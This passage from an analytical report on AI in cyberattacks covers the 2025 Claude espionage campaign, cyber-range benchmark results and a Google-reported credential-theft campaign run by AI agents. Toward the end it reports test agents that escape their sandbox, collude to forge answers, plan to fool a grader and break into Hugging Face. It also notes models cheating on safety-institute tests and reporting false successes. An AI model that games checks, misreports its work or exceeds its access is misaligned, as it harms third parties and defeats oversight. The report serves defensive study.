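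Anthropic doesn't dispute this. Its report describes the group as relying overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. Anthropic and its critics disagree about whether this matters. Ordinary tools make an attack easier to detect, and Beaumont is right that defenders did not need new products to spot them. But Anthropic's main claim was about labour. Someone using Metasploit still has to choose a tool, read the result and decide what to try next, and in this campaign Claude did most of that.

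Ars Technica also questioned how useful the automation was when so few attacks succeeded. Four of about 30 targets were breached, a success rate of about 13%, and nobody knows what a human team would have achieved against the same organisations. A spy agency may accept a low rate if each attempt takes an operator only minutes at a time. The result is less impressive if the harness took months to build, and Anthropic has not published an estimate of how long that took.

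Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get such good results from models that gave everyone else so much trouble. The attackers had trouble too, as the invented findings show, but they had also built a specialised harness and assigned people to check the output, which ordinary chatbot users don't do.

Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the report "marketing guff". Anthropic does have an interest in the story, since it sells Claude to security companies and the report advises defenders to use more AI. At the hearing, Graham used the case to argue for government testing of models and for limits on exports of advanced chips to China. But the company also admitted that spies had used its product to break into government agencies, and that it had taken up to two weeks to notice. Graham repeated the account under oath. Anthropic is therefore very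 unlikely to have invented the campaign, though it could still have exaggerated it.

Most of the later evidence also comes from Anthropic. MITRE has added the campaign to ATT&CK, but its entry draws on the company's account and so doesn't confirm it independently. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared GTG-1002 with other malicious users of Claude. It examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Only 54 used AI for lateral movement, and the most common use was developing malware and other tools before an attack.

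GTG-1002 used 30 of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue, compared with 16 for the median account. Some accounts that the study rated low-risk used more than 30, but Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100 because it had linked the techniques into one operation that Claude could carry out. They designed the score, and Klein had also led the original investigation, so the score mainly shows why Anthropic considers the case important. The comparison between accounts is more useful, and suggests that the campaign was unusual for its time. That may be why people who knew how hackers normally used chatbots found it so implausible.

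By September 2026, the campaign no longer looked so unusual. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. People still chose the targets and reviewed what to steal. In one case, Russian spies used hotel Wi-Fi to reach their victims, a method on which Microsoft had published findings in July. Anthropic included indicators of compromise this time. According to Martin's *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026), security experts largely applauded the report.

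The newer cases make the 2025 account much more believable, because other groups later did similar things and another company saw part of the activity. But they cannot confirm the 80–90% estimate, which still depends on records that only Anthropic holds.

### The five questions

The attackers chose the target organisations and aimed to obtain intelligence from them. A sub-agent might receive only an instruction to test a set of passwords, so the overall aim was clearer in the harness and the operators' plans than in any single session with Claude.

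It is less clear who chose the sub-goals. Anthropic says that Claude broke complex attacks into separate tasks. On the same page of the report, it calls Claude an "execution engine" inside a larger system, whose own logic tracked the attack and managed the move between phases. If ordinary code determined the order of the phases, Claude planned only the work within each. Even so, it had far more to decide than the model in PromptLock, because nobody could have listed in advance which internal systems it would find or which stolen password would open them.

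The evidence of adaptation is limited for a similar reason. Claude based its next steps on what it found, for example by writing an exploit for a particular flaw or using a stolen credential to access a new machine. Anthropic gives no example of Claude finding another route after a defender blocked it, as the Tarn Freight agent did at the firewall. Most of the 30 targets kept the attackers out, and an account of what Claude tried next at any of them would have been useful. The Russian group in the 2026 report is a clearer case, because its agents rebuilt malware whenever a security product detected it.

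Only one of the three measures of speed, the request rate, has a published figure. At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic originally wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected the error a day later. A simple scanning program can be just as fast, so the pace does not prove that an autonomous model was at work, although Anthropic treats it as proof. Better evidence is that Claude took in far more data than it wrote as text, which suggests that it was analysing stolen files rather than writing advice for a person to read. Anthropic did not report how long any intrusion took from entry to theft, or how soon after a patch Claude could produce an exploit.

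People built the harness, selected the victims, approved the main steps, checked the results and took over the access afterwards. Anthropic used their working hours as evidence of who they were. Those hours also indicate how much the campaign needed them, because a fully autonomous attack would have no reason to pause for lunch or weekends. If Claude finished its reconnaissance on a Friday evening, it probably had to wait until Monday for approval to start the intrusion.

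## What agents achieve on practice networks

Only Anthropic has the records of what Claude did in the 2025 campaign, so nobody outside the company can check them. Evaluators avoid this problem by using cyber ranges, practice networks where they can let an agent attack, log everything it does and repeat the attack with other models. They also run smaller tests of single skills, such as writing an exploit.

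The scores go out of date quickly. Most of the detailed results come from the first half of 2026, and newer models have since outperformed the ones tested. The results are still useful for showing where agents got stuck and how much later models have improved.

### The British government's two ranges

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, built a practice range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small corporate network that the attacker has already got into. The agent has to steal data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps. It must exploit flaws, steal credentials, move between machines and work out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours.

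*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a scoring system that divides the steps into nine milestones and gives an agent credit for each one it reaches, even if it never finds the database. The harness is a simple loop with a standard collection of security-testing tools. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. A model cannot take in that much text at once, so the harness condenses earlier parts of the session as it goes.

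In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The seven failed attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, a little over halfway through the range. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

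A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance. But six in ten is a high rate for such a long attack. If all 32 steps were necessary and equally hard, the model would have to complete each one about 98.4% of the time, including any retries, to reach that rate.

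Results on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, are better evidence that the newer version had improved. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The April version of Mythos Preview never completed the attack because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its attempts are little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed the attack in three of ten attempts.

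AISI also gives models shorter tasks that each test a few skills in isolation. It compares models by the length of task they complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes experts. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, could manage tasks of about 16 minutes. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did so well that the tests could no longer measure them properly. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt.

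The same models were much less reliable on the ranges, even with 40 times as many tokens. Linking skills into one long attack is evidently harder than using them separately.

### Eight networks with many dead ends

In The Last Ones, the attacker starts with access to a small network. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, built at Fudan University in Shanghai, that also covers breaking in from outside. Its eight ranges contain 156 machines in total, and each range has several connected networks. Of these machines, 43 lie on an intended attack route and the other 113 are decoys.

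The agent receives only the address of the entry point and must take over as much of the range as it can. It has 500 steps and two hours. A program checks each machine for markers in places that show whether the agent gained an ordinary user's rights or full control. The team gave each model three attempts.

| Model | Average score | Targets reached in at least one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 43.9% |
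| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 5.7% | 12.2% |

Claude's score excludes 12 attempts in which it refused to attack. GPT-5.5 reached 46.3% when the researchers told it the network's layout and which weaknesses to exploit.

The gap between the two columns shows how much results varied from one attempt to the next. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 attacked a vulnerable message server with a ready-made exploit and failed. In another, it wrote its own exploit and took over the machine.

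One of GPT-5.5's better runs closely resembled a real intrusion. The model broke into a reporting program, gained full control of that machine and found an administrator's password in its database. It used the password to enter a website server in a second network, and from there reached a third. It did not find the credentials it needed to complete the route.

Liu and colleagues identify two main reasons why agents stalled. The agents spent many steps on machines that had no usable weakness, where an experienced tester would have looked for more promising ones. They also failed to use the machines they had already taken over. In one range, the agents broke into the company's internal wiki but did not search it systematically for passwords. The wiki held the way into a code repository, where an attacker could have found a flaw in another program. No model completed this route, and neither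 did PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for security testing.

The agents could often do the technical work of breaking into a machine, but they missed connections like the one the fictional Tarn Freight agent made between the nightly backups and the contracts.

Getting in from outside was harder still. In a separate test, the team gave agents up to 150 steps per attempt to exploit 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, some planted and some already there. GPT-5.5 found and exploited 16.1% of the flaws on average, and 28.2% in at least one of three attempts. Its success rate fell from 35% for flaws two actions from the front page to 11% for those six actions away. Agents failed mostly because they never reached the vulnerable page, and their results improved considerably when the researchers told them which pages to attack.

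GPT-5.5 also found flaws that the researchers did not know about. One was a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program, that let an attacker write files to locations that should have been off limits.

### Turning a known flaw into an exploit

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested one part of an attack in much more detail. Its 898 tasks come from real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites) and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system).

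In each task, the agent receives a program's source code, a description of a known flaw in it, and an input that triggers the flaw but may only crash the program. The agent must turn this into an exploit that runs code with rights it should not have. To prove that the exploit works, the agent must retrieve a secret string that it cannot reach legitimately. A second AI then reads the record of the attempt to check that the agent used the intended flaw.

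The main test allowed one two-hour attempt per task, with the models' safeguards and the targets' standard defences switched off. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54. No other model solved more than 15.

The researchers then repeated the solved tasks with the usual defences switched on, such as placing code and data at random memory addresses so that an attacker cannot predict where they are.

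| Type of target | Mythos Preview, defences off → on | GPT-5.5, defences off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 → 25 | 71 → 10 |
| V8 | 38 → 17 | 27 → 3 |
| Linux kernel | 12 → 3 | 22 → 8 |
| Total | 157 → 45 | 120 → 21 |

Standard defences therefore stopped most of the exploits. Those that got through are still a concern because real computers rely on these defences.

Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than the totals suggest. Anthropic helped run Mythos Preview's tests and gave the model extra instructions. Claude alone judged whether Mythos Preview's exploits were valid, while two judges assessed GPT-5.5's. In an audit of 58 attempts, Claude wrongly accepted two that had used a different flaw, and the other judge made no mistakes. GPT-5.5 also did better on the kernel, which the researchers consider the hardest target.

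Both models often obtained the secret string by exploiting a flaw other than the one supplied, which did not count as a success. Mythos Preview did this 69 times and GPT-5.5 90 times, in addition to their counted successes. Usually they had come across a more useful flaw nearby. In a few cases, the agent decided that the supplied flaw was unusable and searched the program for a new one. That is adaptation in the full sense, because the agent gave up an assigned sub-goal and found another route to the same result.

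Solving a task shows that an agent can exploit a particular flaw once someone has pointed it out. An intruder would first have to find an organisation running the vulnerable version and get the exploit to it. A flaw in V8 is useful only if a victim opens a malicious page. In the kernel tasks, the attacker can already run programs on the machine, so these tasks test gaining privileges rather than initial access.

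Once the exploit has worked, the intruder still has to find credentials, reach other machines and recognise the right data. But an intruder may not need an exploit. The Tarn Freight agent, for example, got in with a leaked password.

Mythos Preview could also solve more tasks than it did within the two-hour limit. When the researchers allowed six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour. Across all the experiments, the models together solved 239 different tasks. Some of the remaining tasks may be impossible, since nobody has shown that every flaw in the collection can be exploited.

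### Newer models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model qualifies if it can do either of two things without a person's help:

- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems;
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

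OpenAI ran Astra on an updated ExploitGym of 869 tasks and found that it did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An article about the launch, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Astra's score as 42.4%, or about 370 tasks. Mythos Preview's score of 157 tasks was 17.5% of the original set. The comparison is rough because OpenAI limited tokens instead of time and kept the agents offline.

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8. OpenAI suspects the model remembered some of them from its training. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different one from 2024 and used that. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on these, according to noze. Memory may not explain the whole difference, since the original test gives partial credit and counts the best result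 from five attempts. Astra also found two zero-days during the newer test and used them in its exploits.

The security company Irregular tested Astra independently of these benchmarks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes results from FrontierCyber, in which the model attacks current software and devices with no planted flaws, and from CyScenarioBench, which tests long attacks from start to finish.

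| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

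Irregular assigned the difficulty levels in advance, but they predicted AI performance poorly. Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and Sol did about equally badly on all levels below elite.

The two companies' findings on well-protected targets appear to conflict. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts gave Astra two targets that OpenAI describes as hardened, a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, and Astra broke both. It took 29 hours to break a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The kernel attack took less than 12 hours. People supervised the model for safety but gave it no technical ideas.

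The test conditions may explain the difference. OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 sub-agents, while Irregular kept it off the public internet. Each company also chose its own targets, and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. OpenAI's result shows that Astra can sometimes defeat strong protections when it has plenty of time and computing power, but two targets are little evidence that it can do so in "many" critical systems.

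Anthropic's models have also improved since Mythos Preview, though apparently in smaller steps. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks such as developing exploits, and later found that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. Mythos 5.2 followed in November 2026. It was better at discovering flaws, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

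The Fable models are harder to assess because their safeguards affect the results. When Fable 5 detected a cyber task, it handed the work to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so it scored about the same as that model. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, although Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. A Fable score therefore reflects what an ordinary customer can get from the model, which may be much less than it could do without safeguards.

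OpenAI's safeguards had a similar effect on ExploitGym. With the default filters on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits, and in 88% of tasks the filters stopped the model before it used any tools.

An attacker running an open-weight model does not face such filters. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap has stayed the same, open-weight models roughly as capable as Mythos Preview was in April would have become available between August and November. The spring scores may therefore be a reasonable guide to what an attacker could do by the end of the year without any company's permission.

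### Which failures remain

Early in 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* described agents that lost track of an operation, issued irrelevant commands and could not recover from simple errors. Later models have made more progress on some of these problems than on others.

Agents have largely stopped losing track of their work during long attacks, partly because the harness condenses the history and can divide the work among sub-agents. They have completed a 32-step attack six times in ten and worked on a browser exploit for 29 hours, which they could hardly have done if they forgot which machines they controlled.

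Recovery from errors has improved but is still unreliable. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can recover when an intermediate step fails. Astra's average success rate was 59%, more than double Sol's. It solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, so most of its failures were on attacks it could complete.

Agents now issue fewer irrelevant commands, but they still waste actions in less obvious ways. In Liu and colleagues' ranges, agents generally issued sensible commands, though often to machines that were not worth attacking. Astra may waste fewer actions than Sol, since Irregular estimated that each of its successes cost about a third as much, assuming the same price per token.

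Some models give up too soon. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 often decided that a flaw was impossible to exploit and stopped early. It solved seven tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15.

These tests reveal little about one of the main weaknesses in the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude's tendency to report successes that had not happened. On a practice network, an automatic check rejects a false claim and the attempt counts as a failure, but a real attacker has no such check.

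### From a practice network to a real one

AISI's ranges are easier to attack than most real networks. They have no defenders and little defensive software, and an agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. The agent also starts with access to the network, and the designers have made sure there is a way through, which a real network may not have.

Cheating can also make scores misleading. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models that AISI examined used shortcuts or forbidden actions in its cyber tests. ExploitGym uses judges partly to catch cheating, but they cannot keep an agent inside the test. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an ExploitGym evaluation.

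In other respects, results on ranges understate what attackers could do. AISI uses a simple harness, and the models it tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens. A well-funded group could spend more, build better tools and make repeated attempts. It could also choose its victims, and three successes in ten attempts may be enough for a criminal with no particular company in mind.

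Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, warns that cyber benchmarks use different tasks, harnesses and definitions of success, so their scores are not directly comparable and do not estimate the risk of real autonomous attacks. For example, nobody can convert GPT-5.5's average of 31.7% across eight ranges into a probability that a given company will be breached.

The tests do support AISI's narrower judgement, made in April, that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, but its judgement still matters because many real networks have weak defences.

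A few tests on real systems suggest that the skills carry over. AISI had several models examine its own research platform, and one found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other people's work and data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, reports a US official's statement that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified systems during an authorised exercise. In both tests, the models searched for weaknesses with the owner's permission, so the results do not show whether an agent could get through unnoticed.

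### When the network fights back

The defences in ExploitGym make an exploit harder to write, but they do not change in response to the attacker. Some of Liu and colleagues' ranges are more realistic and provide the most direct evidence of how agents adapt to opposition. Their defences include antivirus software that deletes suspicious files, decoy services that record anyone who connects to them, and machines that restart periodically, which removes an agent's access unless it has made that access persistent. In some ranges, another AI agent defends the network by watching for signs such as repeated failed logins and reacting to them.

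When antivirus software deleted a malicious file that gave the attacking agents control of a server, they could rewrite the file and quickly get back in. Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign contains no such example, but the adaptation was modest. The agents changed how the file looked and kept the same plan, which is much easier than working out a new route to the objective.

The agents were much worse at avoiding attention, repeatedly connecting to the decoy services and triggering warnings in the logs. Liu and colleagues conclude that stealth remains a major difficulty for agents. The experiment doesn't show how much the defences reduced the agents' success, because the defended ranges also differ from the others in layout and required skills.

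Irregular's tests of a newer model, Astra, had a similar result. Astra scored almost the same as Sol at evasion, 52% against 51%, but improved on it in every other category. Irregular used only 22 short tasks across three categories, so a few different results could have changed this finding. Still, the finding is consistent with the NCSC's observation that real attacks using agent software are noisy.

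An agent's noise helps a defender only if a person or an automated tool acts on it before the agent reaches its objective. GPT-5.5's attempts on the eight ranges lasted 85 minutes on average, less time than many companies would take to investigate an alert at night. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time incident response to its own ranges, which would let it measure how often an agent finishes before the defenders stop it.

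## A credential theft campaign built and launched in six hours

In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud (the computers and storage it rents over the internet) and used it to run a team of AI agents. The operation stole thousands of third-party credentials in less than six hours. The attacker was apparently after money.

Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, handled the case, and Google Threat Intelligence Group described it in a report published on 8 September 2026. The news coverage draws on that report, so it doesn't independently confirm the facts.

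### When the six hours began

The campaign had three parts:

1. The attacker broke into the cloud.
2. The attacker gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of prepared instructions, and the AI planned the campaign and built the software for it.
3. The agents scanned for vulnerable systems and harvested credentials.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* places the six hours after the break-in. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) gives the same order of events. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* first says the agents also carried out the break-in, but its fuller description says the attacker took over the cloud in order to deploy them. The agents therefore probably had no part in the break-in, and the press accounts don't explain how the attacker got in or how long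 it took.

They also don't separate the time the AI spent building the software from the time it spent stealing credentials. It could have spent five hours building and one stealing, or the reverse, so the six-hour total doesn't show how fast it did either.

### What the agents did

The prompt was simple, according to ITPro, and most of the guidance came from playbooks, which were prepared text files of procedures for the agents to follow.

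In *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (Markovic, 2026), Google's researchers list three jobs that the AI handled "without manual intervention". It managed the series of programs that scanned for vulnerabilities, it fixed problems as they arose, and it applied the rules for switching between network addresses. Switching addresses helps an attacker continue when a target blocks one.

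Google calls the system "multi-agent", but the press accounts don't describe each agent's role. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* describes how agents divided such work in a different operation. Its harness, SecFlow, turned short objectives into tasks for specialised agents. The agents shared storage, so later ones could use what earlier ones had discovered. The AI organised the work, but the break-ins relied on conventional scripts, published exploit code and leaked credentials.

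The six-hour campaign probably relied on ordinary tools in a similar way. CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers saw novelty only in how fast and independently the AI coordinated the hacking techniques, not in the techniques themselves. Having a model read every reply from every system it scanned would also have been slow and expensive.

This kind of campaign suits an unreliable agent. Errors that would ruin a long intrusion do less harm in a mass theft, because each target takes only a few steps and no single target matters. Agents that tried 50,000 systems and succeeded on only 2% would still steal credentials from 1,000. But a fault in the shared software affects every target at once, so an agent that can repair the software while it is running is very useful to the attacker.

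### What was stolen

"Thousands of credentials" could mean a hundred victims or several thousand, because one badly configured server can expose dozens of passwords and access keys. The press accounts don't give the number of victims or the types of credentials. They also omit the number of systems the agents attacked, so nobody can calculate a failure rate.

It is also unclear how many of the credentials worked. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude reported some credentials that didn't work, and an untested total could include many that are expired or invalid.

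Stolen credentials are worth little until somebody sorts them and uses or sells them. The DFIR Report's *Bissa scanner exposed* (2026) describes another AI-assisted mass theft, which investigators reconstructed from the operator's exposed server. That operator checked the stolen data and focused on organisations that seemed valuable enough, especially in finance, cryptocurrency and retail. The attacker in the six-hour campaign may still have had this work to do when the harvesting ended.

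In its September report, Google also describes finding an exposed server that ran a system called Recon, which organised and checked more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets. Markovic and CyberInsider both treat this as a separate discovery, so the figure doesn't apply to the six-hour campaign. The report also covers TeamPCP, a criminal group that steals credentials by tampering with software that other developers reuse, but the press accounts do not attribute the six-hour campaign to the group.

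### Running agents at a victim's expense

An attacker who runs agents normally has to pay for computers and a model. The model can be expensive because the harness sends it the full session history at every turn, and each extra agent makes its own requests. Markovic quotes Google's researchers, who call the cost of premium models and powerful computers "one of the primary barriers" for attackers who want to use AI. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that cost, restricted access to models, and criminals' lack of any reason to change their methods were all starting to weaken as barriers.

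The six-hour attacker used the victim's cloud and so avoided at least some of the cost of computers. The press accounts don't say who paid for the chatbot. Other attackers in Google's report found ways to make victims pay for AI as well:

- In April, an attacker used an exposed access token for GitHub, a service where developers store code, to start machines with powerful graphics processors at a victim's expense.
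- Google suspects that UNC6508, a group it links to China, installed open-weight models in the clouds of organisations it had broken into.
- According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), attackers also stole keys for AI services. Whoever owns such a key usually pays for what the thief does with it.

The open-weight models behind New York University's prototype were too large to hide on most victims' computers, but attackers can often start a suitable machine on demand in a company's cloud. No AI company sees the requests sent to a model running there. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* points out that detection then depends more on the victim's own cloud security.

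Criminals can also buy access to a model. *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, by the security company Intezer, examines underground chatbots such as WormGPT, which have no content filters. Users still have to pay for a subscription, and the chatbots are far less capable than the best commercial models. Intezer considers them useful for writing scam emails or simple malware but less so for long autonomous attacks.

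Attackers who don't pay for computing can profit even when few attempts succeed. Suppose each attempt costs $1 in computing and one in 500 yields credentials worth $100. An attacker who pays for the computing spends $500 to earn $100 and soon gives up, but one who uses a victim's resources can continue as long as the access lasts. The victim may notice and end that access at any moment, so the attacker has good reason to finish quickly.

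The arrangement also hides the attacker. The six-hour campaign's traffic came from the victim's network addresses, so a target would have seen connections from a legitimate organisation. Tracing those connections would have led to that victim, as did the bills for the cloud account.

Running the agents in the victim's cloud gives the victim evidence it would not otherwise have, because unfamiliar machines and unusual use of AI services can show up in its logs and on its bill. CyberInsider advises organisations to monitor for both, but a six-hour operation may well be over before anyone looks at the bill. Running the agents there probably also helped Mandiant, because traces of the prepared instructions could have remained.

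### How much of the speed was new

Attackers do not need AI to reach thousands of targets quickly, as the Morris worm showed, and much of the 2026 campaign was work they had automated long before.

| Part of the campaign | Before AI agents | What the agents probably changed |
|---|---|---|
| Planning it and building the software | Skilled people, unless they had a finished toolkit | The AI did both within the six hours |
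| Scanning many systems | Automatic | Little |
| Collecting credentials | Automatic, once somebody had written the scripts | Little |
| Switching network addresses | Automatic | Little, unless the agents chose when to switch |
| Fixing faults during the campaign | A person had to notice and understand each one | The AI did it without waiting for a person |

The agents therefore saved time mainly before the scanning started and whenever something went wrong. Morris similarly argues in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* that defenders rely partly on the time attackers spend moving between tasks, and that agents can shorten it.

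Nobody has published a direct comparison with human attackers, but a skilled team starting from nothing would probably have needed days to write, connect and debug the software. A gang that already had a tested toolkit could have started scanning immediately and might have finished sooner than the agents.

The prepared instructions make the comparison even harder. If they were a few general pages, the AI did a great deal in six hours, but if somebody had refined them over weeks of earlier attacks, the six hours were only the last part of a longer project. The same problem applies to the harness in the 2025 espionage campaign.

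Other published attack times are poor comparisons. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes attackers who used language models to automate credential harvesting and went from a developer's computer to full control of a cloud in less than 72 hours. Those attackers were moving deep into one organisation, while the later six-hour campaign took credentials in bulk. The three-day average from 2025 also describes attacks on single organisations.

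The claim that holds up best is ITPro's report that the agents let the attacker work at a speed and scale usually associated with larger, better-resourced groups. That would matter even if an established gang could have matched the six hours, because many more people could then attempt such a campaign. The claim is also consistent with the security company Recorded Future's (2026) finding that AI-enabled attacks in the first half of 2026 mostly added to established methods of intrusion.

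John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, expects criminals to "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

### The five questions

The attacker set the objective, which was to collect credentials in bulk. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that the agents extended it.

It is less certain how far the AI chose its own sub-goals. It planned the campaign using playbooks that somebody had already written. If these listed the stages in order, the AI chose only how to carry out each one, much as Claude may have done in 2025. If they described only general methods, the AI did much more of the planning. Google's researchers could settle this by publishing an outline of the playbooks without the harmful details.

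The agents dealt with problems themselves, but they weren't necessarily adapting to a defence. "Troubleshooting" could mean repairing a scanning program that crashed on an unexpected reply, which involves no defender, or finding another way into a system after the first had failed. Switching addresses helps against blocking, but ordinary software can do it on a fixed schedule. The press accounts contain no example of a new route like the one the Tarn Freight agent found.

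The six hours are closest to one of the three measures of speed, the time from entry to objective, if entry means the break-in to the cloud. That time could have been minutes for each victim. The press accounts don't include the rate of actions. They also don't identify the flaws that the agents looked for, so the time from patch to exploit is unknown.

People gained the first access, wrote the prompt and supplied the instructions. They presumably also used or sold the credentials. Unlike the operators of the 2025 campaign, they apparently did not have to approve each important step as the agents worked. This is a real increase in autonomy, but it was easier to allow here because a thief with thousands of interchangeable targets can ignore most mistakes, even the kind that might lose a spy access to a ministry.

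Google did not present the case as fully autonomous hacking. SiliconANGLE reports that the company had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. CyberInsider reports the narrower claim that Google had seen no attacker use AI to both discover and exploit zero-days from start to finish. This claim is easier to reconcile with agents that ran the scanning unattended. Two months later, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), Google reported a system that exploited already patched flaws without human input.

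## OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when several hundred AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They took credentials and private data from its production systems to try to pass the test.

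Unlike the spies and thieves in earlier cases, OpenAI wanted nothing from its victim, Hugging Face, and it did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The evidence is much better than for the 2025 espionage campaign, because companies on both sides of the attack had records of it. Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from logs. OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and it showed about 1,300 of these to three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), acknowledges some limits. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, and the transcripts were so long that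 the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read them. They noticed no case of Sol lying to them, but could not rule that out.

### From a test to a break-in

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a known flaw to retrieve a secret string. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on it. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Under the instructions, an agent could use only the flaw it had been given and would fail if it used another approach.

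Many agents had no way to succeed under those rules. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets may be impossible to exploit through the intended flaw, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Most of the trouble came from these unsolved tasks, which made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

The agents' reasoning shows how one sub-goal led to the next:

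1. Pass the test. This was the objective that OpenAI had set.
2. Get the secret string another way. Within four hours of making contact with one another, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its strings, so they could produce the right one without exploiting anything.
3. Make the answer look legitimate. Some agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic grader would reject a string obtained by cheating.
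4. Find out how the grader worked, so that they could fool it.
5. Get into Hugging Face, which the agents guessed might hold records of other ExploitGym runs.

OpenAI (2026) first gave a simpler public account on 21 July, saying that the models had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions and were "hyperfocused" on finding one. In that account, the models were trying to solve the benchmark, so they sought the answers and broke into the company that held them.

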